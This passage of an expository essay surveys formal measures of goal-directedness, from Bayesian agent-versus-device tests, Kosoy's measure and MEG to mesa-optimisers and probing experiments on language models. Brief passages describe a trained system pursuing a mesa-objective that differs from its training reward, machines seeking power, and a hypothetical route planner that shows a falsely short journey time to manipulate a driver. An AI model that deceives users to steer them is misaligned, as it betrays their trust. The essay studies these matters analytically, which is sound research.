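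(1/44) / (1/44 + 1/286) ≈ 0.87.

Corners strengthen the case for the agent hypothesis because, when the triangle meets a situation for the first time, the device hypothesis assigns each action a probability of 1/4, while the agent hypothesis already assigns a higher probability to the action that leads to the balloon.

In the experiments, a triangle that went straight to the magenta balloon was about 940 times more likely to behave that way if it was an agent than if it was a device. Another triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough, but the agent explanation was still favoured by a factor of almost 100,000, because the difficulty of the route outweighed the wasted steps. For a triangle that ran in circles for 25 steps, the device explanation was favoured by a factor of more than 200 million. A triangle that turned whenever it met a wall was also classified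 as a device, although its behaviour could be described as having the goal of avoiding walls.

These results depend on which possibilities each hypothesis includes. In one run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then changed course for another. If agents had to keep the same goal throughout, the device hypothesis explained the path better. When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change goals occasionally, the agent hypothesis explained it much better. The circling triangle counts as a device partly because running in circles isn't on the list of possible goals.

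The comparison also always favours one of the two hypotheses, even if both predict the behaviour poorly. When the triangle chose 100 actions at random, the observer gave it a 92% chance of being a device, but only because the agent hypothesis predicted its path even worse than the device hypothesis did. Assuming that all four actions were equally likely would have predicted the path about 20 times better than the device hypothesis did.

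For the general case, Orseau and colleagues suggest giving each description a weight that halves with every extra bit of length. But a planning program together with a goal is also a rule from inputs to outputs, so the device hypothesis includes every agent, with a few more bits needed to describe the planner. One remedy is to penalise devices for the computing time they need. Agents are then not penalised for their planning, so everything may look like an agent, and Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by doubling the length penalty on goals. Because so many adjustments are possible, the resulting probability is relative to a particular observer, as they acknowledge.

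### Kosoy's definition

Kosoy's measure starts by asking how many random policies would do as well as the agent. *PreDCA*, an overview of her proposal for an AI system that works out who its user is and assists them, gives the measure as

g = −log Pr[U(π) ≥ U(π\*)],

where U is a utility function, π\* is the agent's policy and π is a random one. With logarithms to base 2, g is in bits. If one random policy in 1,024 does at least as well as the agent, g is 10 bits, and each halving of that share adds one more.

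The measure then subtracts K(U), the length in bits of the shortest program that computes U. Without this subtraction, every object would score very well on some utility function. In the overview's example, a piece of furniture such as a table is very good at being exactly the table it is now, but specifying that goal takes a very long utility function. *Goals and short descriptions* uses the same notion of length to distinguish Shah's searching player from the one that follows a table.

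A robot that makes 100 movements, each left or right, can produce 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences. We can give a utility of 1 to the sequence it does produce and 0 to the rest. If the random policies toss a fair coin for each movement, only one in 2¹⁰⁰ does as well as the robot, so g is 100 bits.

If the robot is working through an irregular list, the utility function has to contain the list. There are so few short programs that fewer than one list in 1,000 can be produced by a program more than 10 bits shorter than the list itself. The utility function therefore takes about 100 bits to describe, which cancels the gain, and the twitching robot scores about 0.

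But if the robot always moves left, the goal "1 for moving left every time" might take only 10 bits to describe. The robot then scores 90, even though it follows a fixed rule and would keep following it whatever the result. To exclude it, we also have to check whether the goal is shorter than a direct description of the policy. "Always move left" also takes about 10 bits, so the goal is no shorter.

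Suppose a mouse finds its way to some cheese through an irregular maze with 100 forks. A list of its turns takes 100 bits, but someone who has a map of the maze might need only 20 bits to specify the goal of reaching the cheese. The 20-bit figure is only illustrative, since the actual number depends on the programming language.

| | Gain over random policies | Cost of the goal | Cost of listing or stating the movements |
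|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular list | 100 | about 100 | about 100 |
| Always left | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Route through the maze | 100 | 20 | about 100 |

We can build the comparison with direct descriptions into the measure by changing how we draw random policies. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, which Kosoy co-wrote, suggests drawing them from a distribution that favours simple policies. If "always left" has a 10-bit description, such a distribution produces it about once in 2¹⁰ draws. The gain then falls to 10 bits, and subtracting the length of the goal's description cancels it.

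The problem that troubled Orseau and colleagues may also remove the mouse's advantage, because "search the map for a route to the cheese" is itself a short program, perhaps only slightly longer than the goal. Kosoy first addressed this by counting computing time and memory as well as length, since a search may be short to write but slow to run. She later found that length alone could be enough if we attribute to the agent beliefs that cover every computable world, because no program can work out the best policy for beliefs that broad. This makes the definition work in principle but makes the measure harder to apply to an actual mouse.

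### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a computable measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It measures how much better we can predict a policy by assuming that it pursues a given utility function than by assuming that it chooses at random.

To predict behaviour from a utility function, we have to decide how competent the agent is. MEG covers every level of expected utility that some policy could achieve. Among the policies that achieve each level, it uses the one with the greatest *entropy*, meaning the one whose actions are least predictable. This avoids assuming anything about the agent beyond how well it does. The entropy of a choice is −Σ p log p, summed over the probabilities p of the available actions. With natural logarithms, which MacDermott and colleagues use, it is 0.69 for a fair coin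 toss and 0 for a certain action.

Let M be the set of these maximum entropy policies for a utility function U. The score of a policy π is

MEG(π) = max over m in M of E[ Σ (log m(d | o) − log(1/n)) ].

The sum runs over the agent's decisions. For each decision, d is the action taken, o is what the agent has observed, m(d | o) is the probability that m gives to that action, and n is the number of actions available. E is the average over what happens when the agent follows π.

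Their main example is again a mouse on the middle of three squares, but there is no ice, and the cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right. The mouse sees where the cheese is and moves towards it with probability 0.8. The utility is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't.

Each maximum entropy policy here moves towards the cheese with some fixed probability p. If we predict the mouse with such a policy, the average logarithm of the probability we give to its action is

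0.8 log p + 0.2 log(1 − p).

This is highest at p = 0.8, where it is −0.50. Assuming that the mouse chooses at random gives log ½ = −0.69, so the mouse scores −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. If we set p at 0.9 instead, the improvement over random choice would be only 0.15. Setting p = 1 perfectly predicts a mouse that always goes to the cheese, so that mouse scores 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions.

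The score depends on which variable the utility function is about. Suppose that a mouse always goes left. It gets the cheese half the time, so the average log probability is 0.5 log p + 0.5 log(1 − p). This is highest at p = 0.5, where the prediction is no better than chance, so the mouse scores 0 for cheese. If we instead use a utility function that gives 1 for ending up on the left and 0 otherwise, going left is the only optimal policy, and the mouse gets the maximum score of 0.69.

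If we don't know the agent's utility function, we can choose some target variables and take the highest score over all the utility functions that depend on them. For the variable "gets the cheese or doesn't", there are effectively only three utility functions: preferring the cheese, preferring its absence, and indifference.

### Three propositions

MacDermott and colleagues proved that MEG has three properties that they thought any such measure should have.

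Replacing a utility function U with aU + b, for any a other than 0, doesn't change any policy's MEG score. A more obvious method, based on a standard formula for imperfect agents, lacks this property. The formula gives each action a probability proportional to e raised to the power of its expected utility. If getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it −1, it predicts that the mouse will go to the cheese 88% of the time. If we double both numbers, it predicts 98%. The same perfect mouse would then seem more goal-directed, even though doubling a utility function doesn't change the preferences it represents. MEG avoids this by considering every level of competence.

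The scale factor a can be negative, so a mouse that always avoids the cheese scores 0.69 for goal-directedness towards getting it. MacDermott and colleagues note that we could give such a mouse a negative score instead. Either way, its behaviour is unlikely to be an accident.

The score ranges from 0 to the sum of log n over the agent's decisions, where n is the number of actions available at each decision. A policy that chooses all its actions with equal probability scores 0, whatever the utility function. A policy reaches the maximum if it is uniquely optimal or uniquely the worst. The maximum increases with the number of decisions because a longer series of choices can provide more evidence. Ten choices between two actions allow a score of up to 6.9. Over 100 separate trials, the mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time would have a total score of about 19, which means its behaviour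 would be over 200 million times more probable for a fairly reliable cheese-seeker than for a mouse that chooses at random.

*An agent scores 0 for anything it can't affect.* If the agent's decisions have no influence on its utility, all policies achieve the same expected utility. The random policy has the greatest entropy of these, so assuming the goal doesn't improve our predictions. For example, a farmer who always waters the crops scores 0 for wanting the sun to rise, even though it always does.

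They also proved that if an agent's decisions can affect one set of variables only through a second set, the agent scores at least as highly for the second set as for the first. For example, an agent can affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, so if it is goal-directed towards something next week, it must appear at least as goal-directed towards something tomorrow. We therefore don't have to wait until next week to find evidence of goal-directedness.

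### The CliffWorld experiments

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a grid of four rows and ten columns. The agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right, but a cliff runs along the top row. On 30% of steps, wind blows the agent one square further up than it intended. The goal is worth 10, each cliff square is worth −10, and every other square is worth −1.

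They scored each policy in two ways. *Known-utility* MEG used the rewards above. *Unknown-utility* MEG used a neural network to search for the utility function over the squares that best predicted the policy. The search may miss the best function, so the second score is a lower bound.

In the first experiment, the policies took a random action with probability ε and the best action otherwise. Both scores fell towards 0 as ε increased. At ε values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8, the known-utility score was 2.4, 0.20 and 0.001, and the unknown-utility score was 26.1, 2.9 and 0.10.

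The gap at ε = 0.1 is striking because an agent that never moved at random scored 37.8 on the known utility. A likely reason is that, under MEG's model, an imperfect agent makes mistakes that lose little reward more often than mistakes that lose a lot. The agents in this experiment were as likely to step towards the cliff as to make a harmless detour, so the real rewards predicted their mistakes badly. The neural network could learn a utility function under which these mistakes lost less utility.

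In the second experiment, MacDermott and colleagues used only optimal policies and made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to as many as four.

| Size of goal | Known-utility MEG | Unknown-utility MEG |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

When a goal is easy to reach, many policies do well, so success is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it. This explains most of the fall in the known-utility score, though the score rose slightly from three goal squares to four. The unknown-utility score stayed high because the agent consistently headed for the nearest goal squares. A utility function that rewards only those squares is harder to satisfy and predicts the agent's path better than one that rewards every goal square.

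### What MEG gives the earlier cases

The random-number robot scores 0 for every utility function if all its movements are equally likely. This result is clearer than the one from unique optimality, which depended on whether we counted the tape of random bits as part of the robot.

The twitching robot with a fixed list is a harder case. If it makes 100 movements to the left or right, it scores the maximum of 69 when the target variables are its own movements. MacDermott and colleagues say that any deterministic policy can get the maximum score this way, given a wide enough choice of utility functions, and they avoid the problem by leaving the agent's actions out of the target variables. Suppose the target variable is instead whether a vase breaks, and the robot breaks it because movement 40 happens to be to the left. Only that movement affects the vase, so the robot scores 0.69 out of a possible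 69, which reflects how easily the vase could have been broken by accident.

The shopper with circular tastes gets a positive score even though she isn't coherent. Suppose she is repeatedly offered two different fruits and can take either one or neither, and each pair of fruits comes up equally often. She always takes a fruit, so assuming that she wants fruit rules out one of the three options. No ranking of the fruits helps us predict which one she takes. Her score is log 3 − log 2, or 0.41 per choice.

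The fixed-rule agent scores even higher if it always sees the English menu with all three fruits. It then always takes an apple, and it scores log 3, or 1.10, for wanting apples. If half the menus are in French, it takes an apple half the time and a banana half the time. No utility function on fruit can explain why the language matters, and the score falls to 0.41, the same as the shopper's. Equal scores needn't mean that the two agents are equally goal-directed, because these choices don't test whether either would cycle to the next town.

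The fixed-rule agent scores 1.10 on MEG because MEG compares a goal only with random choice. The rule "take whatever comes first in the alphabet" predicts this agent perfectly on both menus, but that doesn't affect the score. Orseau and colleagues compare a goal with a mechanical rule, and Kosoy's measure can do the same if simple policies are more likely to be drawn at random.

### Changing the situation

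The menus illustrate a limitation that MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge. MEG measures how well a goal predicts behaviour in the situations that arise, so the score can change when the situations do. For example, the clockwork toy gets the maximum score for reaching the left end of its corridor until someone crosses the wires.

Two almost identical policies can have very different scores. Suppose two agents would act the same way in every room of a house, but one turns left at the front door and the other turns right. If one side of the house offers many chances to pursue a goal and the other offers none, that single turn will make their scores very different.

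MacDermott and colleagues suggest, as future work, applying MEG to situations that the experimenter has altered, much as Kenton and colleagues test whether an agent adapts. A real goal should still predict behaviour after the change, unlike a spurious one. Even without such changes, computing MEG requires the ability to run different policies in the environment, so a recording of the agent's behaviour isn't enough.

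### Whether goal-directedness is objective

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score like MEG measures only how well a formal model fits the system. They begin with three cases meant to show problems with MEG.

In the first, there is no cheese. All strategies are then equally good at getting it, so a mouse that wanders at random can't be distinguished from one pursuing cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that the definition makes any agent goal-directed towards anything outside its influence. But under the third proposition, every agent scores 0 for such a goal. They reply that 0 is also the highest score available here, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed towards the cheese. That is true, but a score of 0 only means that the behaviour provides no evidence of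 the goal. It doesn't mean that the mouse doesn't want cheese, as MacDermott and colleagues themselves warn.

In the second case, a stone replaces the mouse. It can't move, so its behaviour is trivially both random and optimal. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the third proposition may deal with this. The second proposition does too, because the stone has only one option, so its maximum score is log 1, which is 0.

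In the third case, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard think the answer depends on how we formalise the case, since the mouse makes choices that lead to different states. If we draw a diagram with an arrow from the mouse's choice to its utility, the third proposition doesn't apply, but its proof still works because it requires only that all policies achieve the same expected utility. The score is therefore 0 with or without the arrow. It could be positive under a different utility function, in which the mouse cared about its route.

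A more reasonable demand behind these cases is that a measure should distinguish pursuing a goal from being able to reach it. Suppose a mouse always goes where it smells cheese, but its nose is wrong one time in five. If our model includes the smell as what the mouse observes, the mouse's behaviour is optimal and its MEG score is 0.69. If we assume instead that the mouse can see where the cheese is, the score is 0.19. MEG can therefore make the distinction, but only if we already know what the mouse can detect. Rajcic and Søgaard mention a proposal by Everitt and colleagues to measure an agent's abilities first and then compare its behaviour with the best it could do.

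Their objection about *granularity* is harder to answer. Does the mouse want this piece of cheese, or would any cheese do? Does it want to stop being hungry? Would it still come if it could only eat the cheese later? We can always add another condition to a description of a goal, and if the condition has held every time we watched, both descriptions predict the behaviour we saw equally well. We can test some of these differences, for example by offering the mouse cream cheese or feeding it beforehand, but there is no end to the conditions we could add.

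The propositions don't determine which variables to use, and MacDermott and colleagues list this choice as a limitation of MEG. If we leave out the variable the agent cares about, the score may be misleadingly low. The score can also change if we divide the outcomes more finely, such as by recording how much cheese the mouse gets instead of whether it gets any.

MEG is even harder to apply when agents interact. Rajcic and Søgaard put two mice in the grid, each of which can smell the cheese and watch the other. If one moves away from the cheese, the other has to decide whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. To predict either mouse, we need to know what it expects the other to do, which depends on what the other expects of it. Game theory has methods for such cases, but they require further assumptions about what the mice know, and the calculations quickly become too large. This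 is a serious practical problem for MEG, though the mice may still have goals that are hard to measure.

Whether all this makes goal-directedness subjective depends on what we expect from an objective measure. Two people who agree on the policy, the environment and the target variables will get the same MEG score, just as two people who agree on what to measure a car's speed against will get the same speed. But we can easily convert a speed relative to the road into a speed relative to another car, while there is no general way to convert a MEG score for cheese into one for avoiding hunger, apart from special cases such as the result about intermediate goals.

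McGregor and colleagues raise a more basic doubt about some researchers' search for an algorithm that uses behaviour to distinguish systems they take to be agents from systems they take not to be. They question whether this is possible even in principle. They regard the intentional stance as optional and hold that, in general, the same system can be interpreted as an agent in many ways. Their companion paper accordingly defines an *as-if agent* only relative to a formal theory of rationality and a choice of its parameters.

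Their theorem supports this doubt as far as optimality is concerned, since every deterministic policy is uniquely optimal for some goal. Measures based on prediction are less permissive, because a goal has to predict behaviour better than some rival explanation and may be penalised for complexity. The goal of making exactly the twitching robot's movements can fail this test, even though the robot achieves it perfectly. But the observer still chooses the rival explanation, the penalty and the variables. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that we might find the right variables by reverse-engineering the system's algorithm, which we can't work out from its behaviour alone.

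## Defining goal-directedness by internal mechanism

The complete noughts-and-crosses table plays to win under every set of rules it covers, so it counts as goal-directed whether we judge by adaptation or by prediction. Some people will still say it has no goal, because nothing in the table represents winning. On their view, an agent has a goal if something inside it represents a result and it chooses actions because they lead to that result. The searching player qualifies because it works out where each move leads and picks one that helps it win.

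If goals depend on internal mechanism, two systems that behave identically in every circumstance can differ in whether they have goals. The planner described earlier values only the signals it sends to its motors, so it sends the same signals as the twitching robot whatever happens. Under this definition, the planner has a goal and the robot doesn't.

### Optimisers and bottle caps

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) defines an *optimiser* as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score highly on an objective function it explicitly represents. Whether something is an optimiser depends on the algorithm it runs, not on what it achieves. A bottle cap that keeps water in a bottle is not an optimiser, because it runs no search itself, even though the person who designed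 it did.

The same distinction applies to neural networks. Training is a search, because it repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a network to improve its score. The resulting network may contain only useful routines, or it may run a search of its own. Hubinger and colleagues call a network of the second kind a *mesa-optimiser* and the function its search optimises its *mesa-objective*.

The mesa-objective needn't match what training rewarded. Suppose training rewards an agent for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. An agent that looks for doors and one that looks for red things score equally well. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, the two agents would head for different things. If we could read an agent's mesa-objective, we could predict which it would head for before putting it in that maze.

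Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the mesa-objective from the *behavioural objective*, which is the objective an ideal observer would infer from the system's behaviour. Even a brick arguably has a behavioural objective, such as a function that assigns 1 to what it does and 0 to anything else. Shah used the same function to show that every policy maximises something, and Hubinger and colleagues agree that it is neither interesting nor useful. The twitching robot has a behavioural objective but no mesa-objective.

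They assume that a system with an internal search will pursue its objective fairly consistently, but they say in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this.

### Searching without pursuing anything

Shah had already argued in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* that search is neither necessary nor sufficient for goal-directedness. His example of search without a goal was an agent that looks through its actions for one whose name begins with A. A commenter replied that the measure of a good action must not depend on names or on how the agent represents its options. The commenter compared Shah's agent to a program that searches for a good policy but stops as soon as one of its memory registers holds a particular value, then outputs whatever policy it is considering. The commenter asked for a counterexample that doesn't depend on representation.

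A route planner such as Google Maps, which Shah brought up in a later discussion, is a good candidate for a system that is goal-directed by its internal mechanism. It represents a destination, compares routes by travel time rather than by name, and picks the fastest. If the motorway takes 30 minutes and the coast road 40, it picks the motorway, and if an accident adds 20 minutes to the motorway, it switches to the coast road. But if the driver parks and goes to sleep, the program does nothing to get the car moving again.

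Shah used the route planner to illustrate a broader claim. A system that finds plans a person can carry out to get what they want might never seek resources or try to survive, depending on how it finds those plans. Kosoy answered that a generally intelligent system would build its own model of the world and discover that resources are useful.

Kosoy's answer gives good reason to expect a general planner's *plans* to include acquiring things. A route planner with a better model of the world might include buying a spare tyre in its plan, but it would still do nothing if the driver ignored the plan. The program's only action is to display a route, and it doesn't choose what to display by predicting the effect on the driver. If it showed a falsely short journey time because it predicted that this would get a tired driver to set off, it would be pursuing the driver's arrival as a goal.

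Search therefore isn't enough unless the system also selects its own actions by where they lead.

| | Represents a result | Searches for ways to reach it | Selects its own actions accordingly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitching robot | No | No | No |
| Complete noughts-and-crosses table | No | No | No |
| Fixed-rule agent | No | Only through names | No |
| Route planner | Yes | Yes | No |
| Planner that values motor signals | Yes | Yes | Yes |

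Shah at first also excluded agents that behave as if they had a goal only because they are guided by another agent, such as one that searches for the action its user would approve of most. A commenter asked why "do what this other agent likes" shouldn't count as a goal. Shah came to agree that such an agent is goal-directed, but still thought it was important to distinguish it from an agent with its own goals.

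### People without a stored goal

Shah argued that search isn't necessary for goal-directedness because many people are goal-directed without having a goal built into the brain that they use to choose actions. Hubinger and colleagues treat people as clearly having such a goal. In their account, plants follow routines that evolution selected, while people also run optimisation algorithms with an objective function stored in the brain. Richard Ngo found the idea of explicit representation tricky, and asked what, if anything, a human brain represents explicitly.

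Part of this disagreement may be about scale. The woman travelling to her brother's wedding surely represents the wedding in some way, since she can tell us where she is going and why. But she may have no stored function that ranks everything she could do with her life. The shopper with circular tastes can't have such a function even for three fruits, because no set of scores fits her preferences. She can still plan a trip to the market, because for that she only needs to rank some fruit above none. The definition is more plausible if we apply it to particular searches rather than to everything a person does.

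Ngo had another objection, which was that the definition doesn't distinguish planners such as people from *gradient descent*, the method that trains neural networks by a long series of small improvements. He proposed looking for six more specific abilities, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser degree:

- *Self-awareness.* It understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world.
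- *Planning.* It considers a wide range of possible sequences of behaviour, including long ones.
- *Consequentialism.* It judges plans by the value of their outcomes.
- *Scale.* Its choice is sensitive to effects that are far away or a long time in the future.
- *Coherence.* It is internally unified in carrying out the plan it judges best. (This is not coherence in the sense of satisfying the axioms.)
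- *Flexibility.* It adapts its plans when circumstances change.

A calculator probably has none of these abilities. A satellite navigation program is consequentialist to a limited extent, because it sends drivers around congestion. A question-answering system might be very capable but never consider long plans, or never judge its answers by their effects. Requiring consequentialism also excludes the rule "take whatever is on the left", which a ban on names alone would allow.

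Ngo included scale in the list because he was trying to identify machines that might seek power in order to achieve large goals. A rat that wants a food pellet right away scores low on scale, but that is no reason to doubt that it wants the pellet. He offered the list as a starting point rather than a complete definition. He also thought that these abilities don't simply emerge from intelligence, and that training has to select for them. He compared this to the human visual system, which does a lot of useful processing but isn't very goal-directed itself.

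### Recognising a training method

To apply any of this to a trained network, we have to find out how it works inside. Xu and Rivera (2024) made an early attempt in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* with classifiers, which are programs that learn to sort examples into categories.

One study used three methods to generate policies that were more and less goal-directed. The first picks a policy at random. The second assigns random rewards throughout an environment and finds a policy that earns nearly as much as possible. The third does the same but rewards only a few states or moves, on the theory that sparse rewards require an agent to look further ahead. A policy's score is how many times more likely it is to come from one method than from a less goal-directed one. If a classifier trained on equal numbers of both gives a probability p to the more goal-directed method, the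 score is p/(1 − p), so a probability of 0.8 gives a score of 4.

The first experiments used only the policies themselves, without looking at anything internal. In small environments with ten states and four actions, the best clue for telling optimal policies from random ones was how often a policy stayed in the same state. Random policies did so more often. Staying put is a doubtful sign that an agent lacks a goal, because an agent that turns a lamp on and keeps it on also spends almost all its time in the same state.

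In a harder test with a simulated taxi, Xu and Rivera changed 70 to 80 actions in trained policies so that the taxi got stuck in loops. Their classifiers rated the damaged policies about as goal-directed as before. They counted this as evidence against their method, though they also questioned whether the test used the right notion of incoherence.

Xu and Rivera looked inside a network only in the last experiment, which used Meta's language model LLaMA-2-7B. Language models learn by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). Xu and Rivera trained one version further on every token in a set of maths solutions, and another on a single random token from each. A classifier learned to tell the two apart from their *activations*, the numbers a network computes as it processes a text. It could also separate versions trained on a different set of maths problems, with over 70% accuracy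 for the version trained on every token. It placed a version trained on ten tokens in between.

Training evidently leaves traces that a classifier can detect, but it is much less clear that these are traces of a goal. A model trained on one token per solution still only learns to predict that token from the text before it, which requires no more planning than learning from all the tokens. Xu and Rivera acknowledge that they have no independent way to identify which models are goal-directed. If we assume that a certain kind of training produces goals, we can't then use a classifier that recognises the training to test that assumption.

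### Having an ability and using it

An agent may fail at a task because it isn't able to do it or because it doesn't try very hard. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by asking how fully a model uses the abilities it has towards a goal it has been given. Their measure is

GD = (actual − random) / (full use − random).

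Here "actual" is the model's average performance, "random" is what it would get by acting at random, and "full use" is what it would get by making full use of its abilities. Suppose the task is to build a tall tower from two blocks. Random choice would give an average height of 15 cm, full use would give 17 cm, and the model's towers average 16.5 cm. The score is then (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.75. A model that measures blocks badly can still score 1 if it does as well as its measuring ability allows.

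To estimate full use, Everitt and colleagues tested each part of a task separately. In the tower task, the model could measure any block as often as it liked, but each measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. For an 8 cm block that is 0.8 cm, and averaging 16 measurements reduces it to 0.2 cm. They first asked the model to find one block's height and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 towers in which the model judged every block with errors of the recorded size and stacked the two that seemed tallest.

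The tests, run in March and April 2025, covered eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Six fell short of fully using their abilities in the tower task, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close enough that the results couldn't rule out full use. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one only once and built a poor pair of towers.

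Another task was to plan two towers of nearly equal height and then build them, while random actions replaced 20% of the model's own and Wikipedia excerpts sometimes interrupted it. No model did this perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very highly for goal-directedness because they built about as well as they did when building was the whole task. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect when they only had to build but did no better than the others at the full task, so they scored lower for goal-directedness despite being the better builders.

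The models ranked in roughly the same order on all the tasks, which suggests that the measure captures a stable property of them. Encouragement had only a limited effect. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even with encouragement it fell well short of making full use of its capabilities.

A model with a low score may still have goals. Everitt and colleagues tested only the goal stated in the prompt, and they point out that developers may also have trained the models to keep answers short and finish promptly. A model that stops measuring early may be pursuing brevity. We also can't infer a model's internal mechanism from a high score. A simple program that always measures each block 16 times and stacks the two tallest would score 1, even if nothing in it represented a tall tower. The measure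 separates effort from ability, but like MacDermott and colleagues' MEG, it relies on behaviour.

### A map inside a language model

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the behaviour of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, and examined its internals. The model had to move through square grids to a marked goal. The grids were 7 to 15 squares wide and ranged from open floors to mazes, and the model could see the whole grid at every step.

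The agent made more mistakes in larger and more crowded grids, but reflecting or rotating a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. It also succeeded every time at a task that required fetching a key and opening a door before reaching the goal.

The researchers then removed the door but left the key, now useless. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one passed a useless key, the model picked up the key 67% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with the goal in the prompt. A model can thus be competent at reaching a goal and consistent across layouts while something other than that goal also influences its choices.

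To see what the model represented, they trained *probes*, small classifiers that extract specific information from a network's activations. Given a square's coordinates, a probe predicted whether the square held the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. The best probe classified about three-quarters of squares correctly in 11-by-11 grids. It located walls poorly, but its top predictions for the positions of the agent and the goal were on average less than two squares off, even in the largest grids.

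Arghal and colleagues then checked the model's moves against the map they had decoded. On average, 82.5% of moves were optimal on that map, as were 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid. The researchers conclude that many of the model's failures came from an imprecise representation of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

This is suggestive, but the real grid generally explained the moves slightly better than the decoded map did. In 7-by-7 grids, 97.3% of moves were optimal on the real grid and 90.1% on the decoded one. Some agreement is also likely by chance, since in open space two of the four possible moves are often equally good. When the researchers allowed for several possible positions of the agent and the goal, the decoded maps explained more moves than the real grid, but allowing more positions also lets more moves count as optimal.

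The probes also detected signs of a plan. A probe could predict the model's next move 41.5% of the time before the model reasoned in words, and 66.5% of the time afterwards. Predicting several moves in a row was much harder, and the best accuracy for all of the first five was 7.3%, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. The accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75% before reasoning to 60% after it, perhaps because the model's activations now mainly encoded its next move.

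Finding the goal's location in the activations doesn't show that the model has a goal. The prompt marks the goal square with a letter, so a model that only had to describe the grid would presumably represent its location too. Arghal and colleagues therefore tested whether the representation guides the model's moves. They replaced some activations with those from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. If the model was using the replaced representation, its move should have changed.

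Replacing activations in a single layer of the network didn't change the move in any of 456 attempts. Replacing them in all layers at once did change it, but doing this for the symbols that describe the grid is almost the same as showing the model a different grid. The information that guides the moves may be spread across many layers. For now, the study provides good evidence that the model represents the result it is supposed to reach, and much weaker evidence that this representation selects its actions.

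### Objections to looking inside

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that better probes would solve the problem. One of their reasons is *multiple realisability*, meaning that different mechanisms can do the same job. Two mice may share the goal of getting cheese although their brains implement it in very different ways, and a single brain may implement it in several ways. A probe trained to detect one mechanism could miss the others.

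They illustrated this by training up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then training probes to identify a network's task from its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Both linear and non-linear probes did no better than chance. They take this to mean that networks don't encode goals directly.

But a network's weights completely determine what it does. Anyone could run a network on both tasks and, unless it happened to be good at both, see which one it had learned. The weights therefore contained the information, and the probes failed to extract it. These networks also only sorted points into categories, which is not pursuing a goal in any sense considered so far. Multiple realisability does make it unlikely that one probe will work for every system. It is less of a problem for the definition, which requires something that represents a result and guides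 action towards it. The definition doesn't specify what that thing is made of, just as the definition of a clock doesn't specify how it works inside.

Their other conceptual objection is that a goal may depend partly on the world outside the agent. A mouse might learn to search for cheese while being aware only of searching for something yellow. We could test this mouse with a yellow sponge. If it goes for the sponge, it seems natural to say that its goal was to find yellow things, which we could have learned from its internal representation. Another of their examples is harder to answer. An astronaut travelling to the Evening Star is travelling to Venus, whether she knows it or not. We couldn't discover this by examining her brain alone, because it depends on which object in the sky her thoughts are about.

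Rajcic and Søgaard also cite a study of mice whose brains tracked their progress through a task. They interpret it as showing that the mice learned a general structure that could lead to several outcomes, and didn't need to represent a particular goal to reach it. If they are right, a definition that requires an explicitly represented objective would exclude some animals that plainly pursue things. Internal mechanism would still matter, because the sense of progress is internal and guides what the mice do next. But someone who searched their brains for a representation of the reward might find none and wrongly conclude that the mice had no goal.
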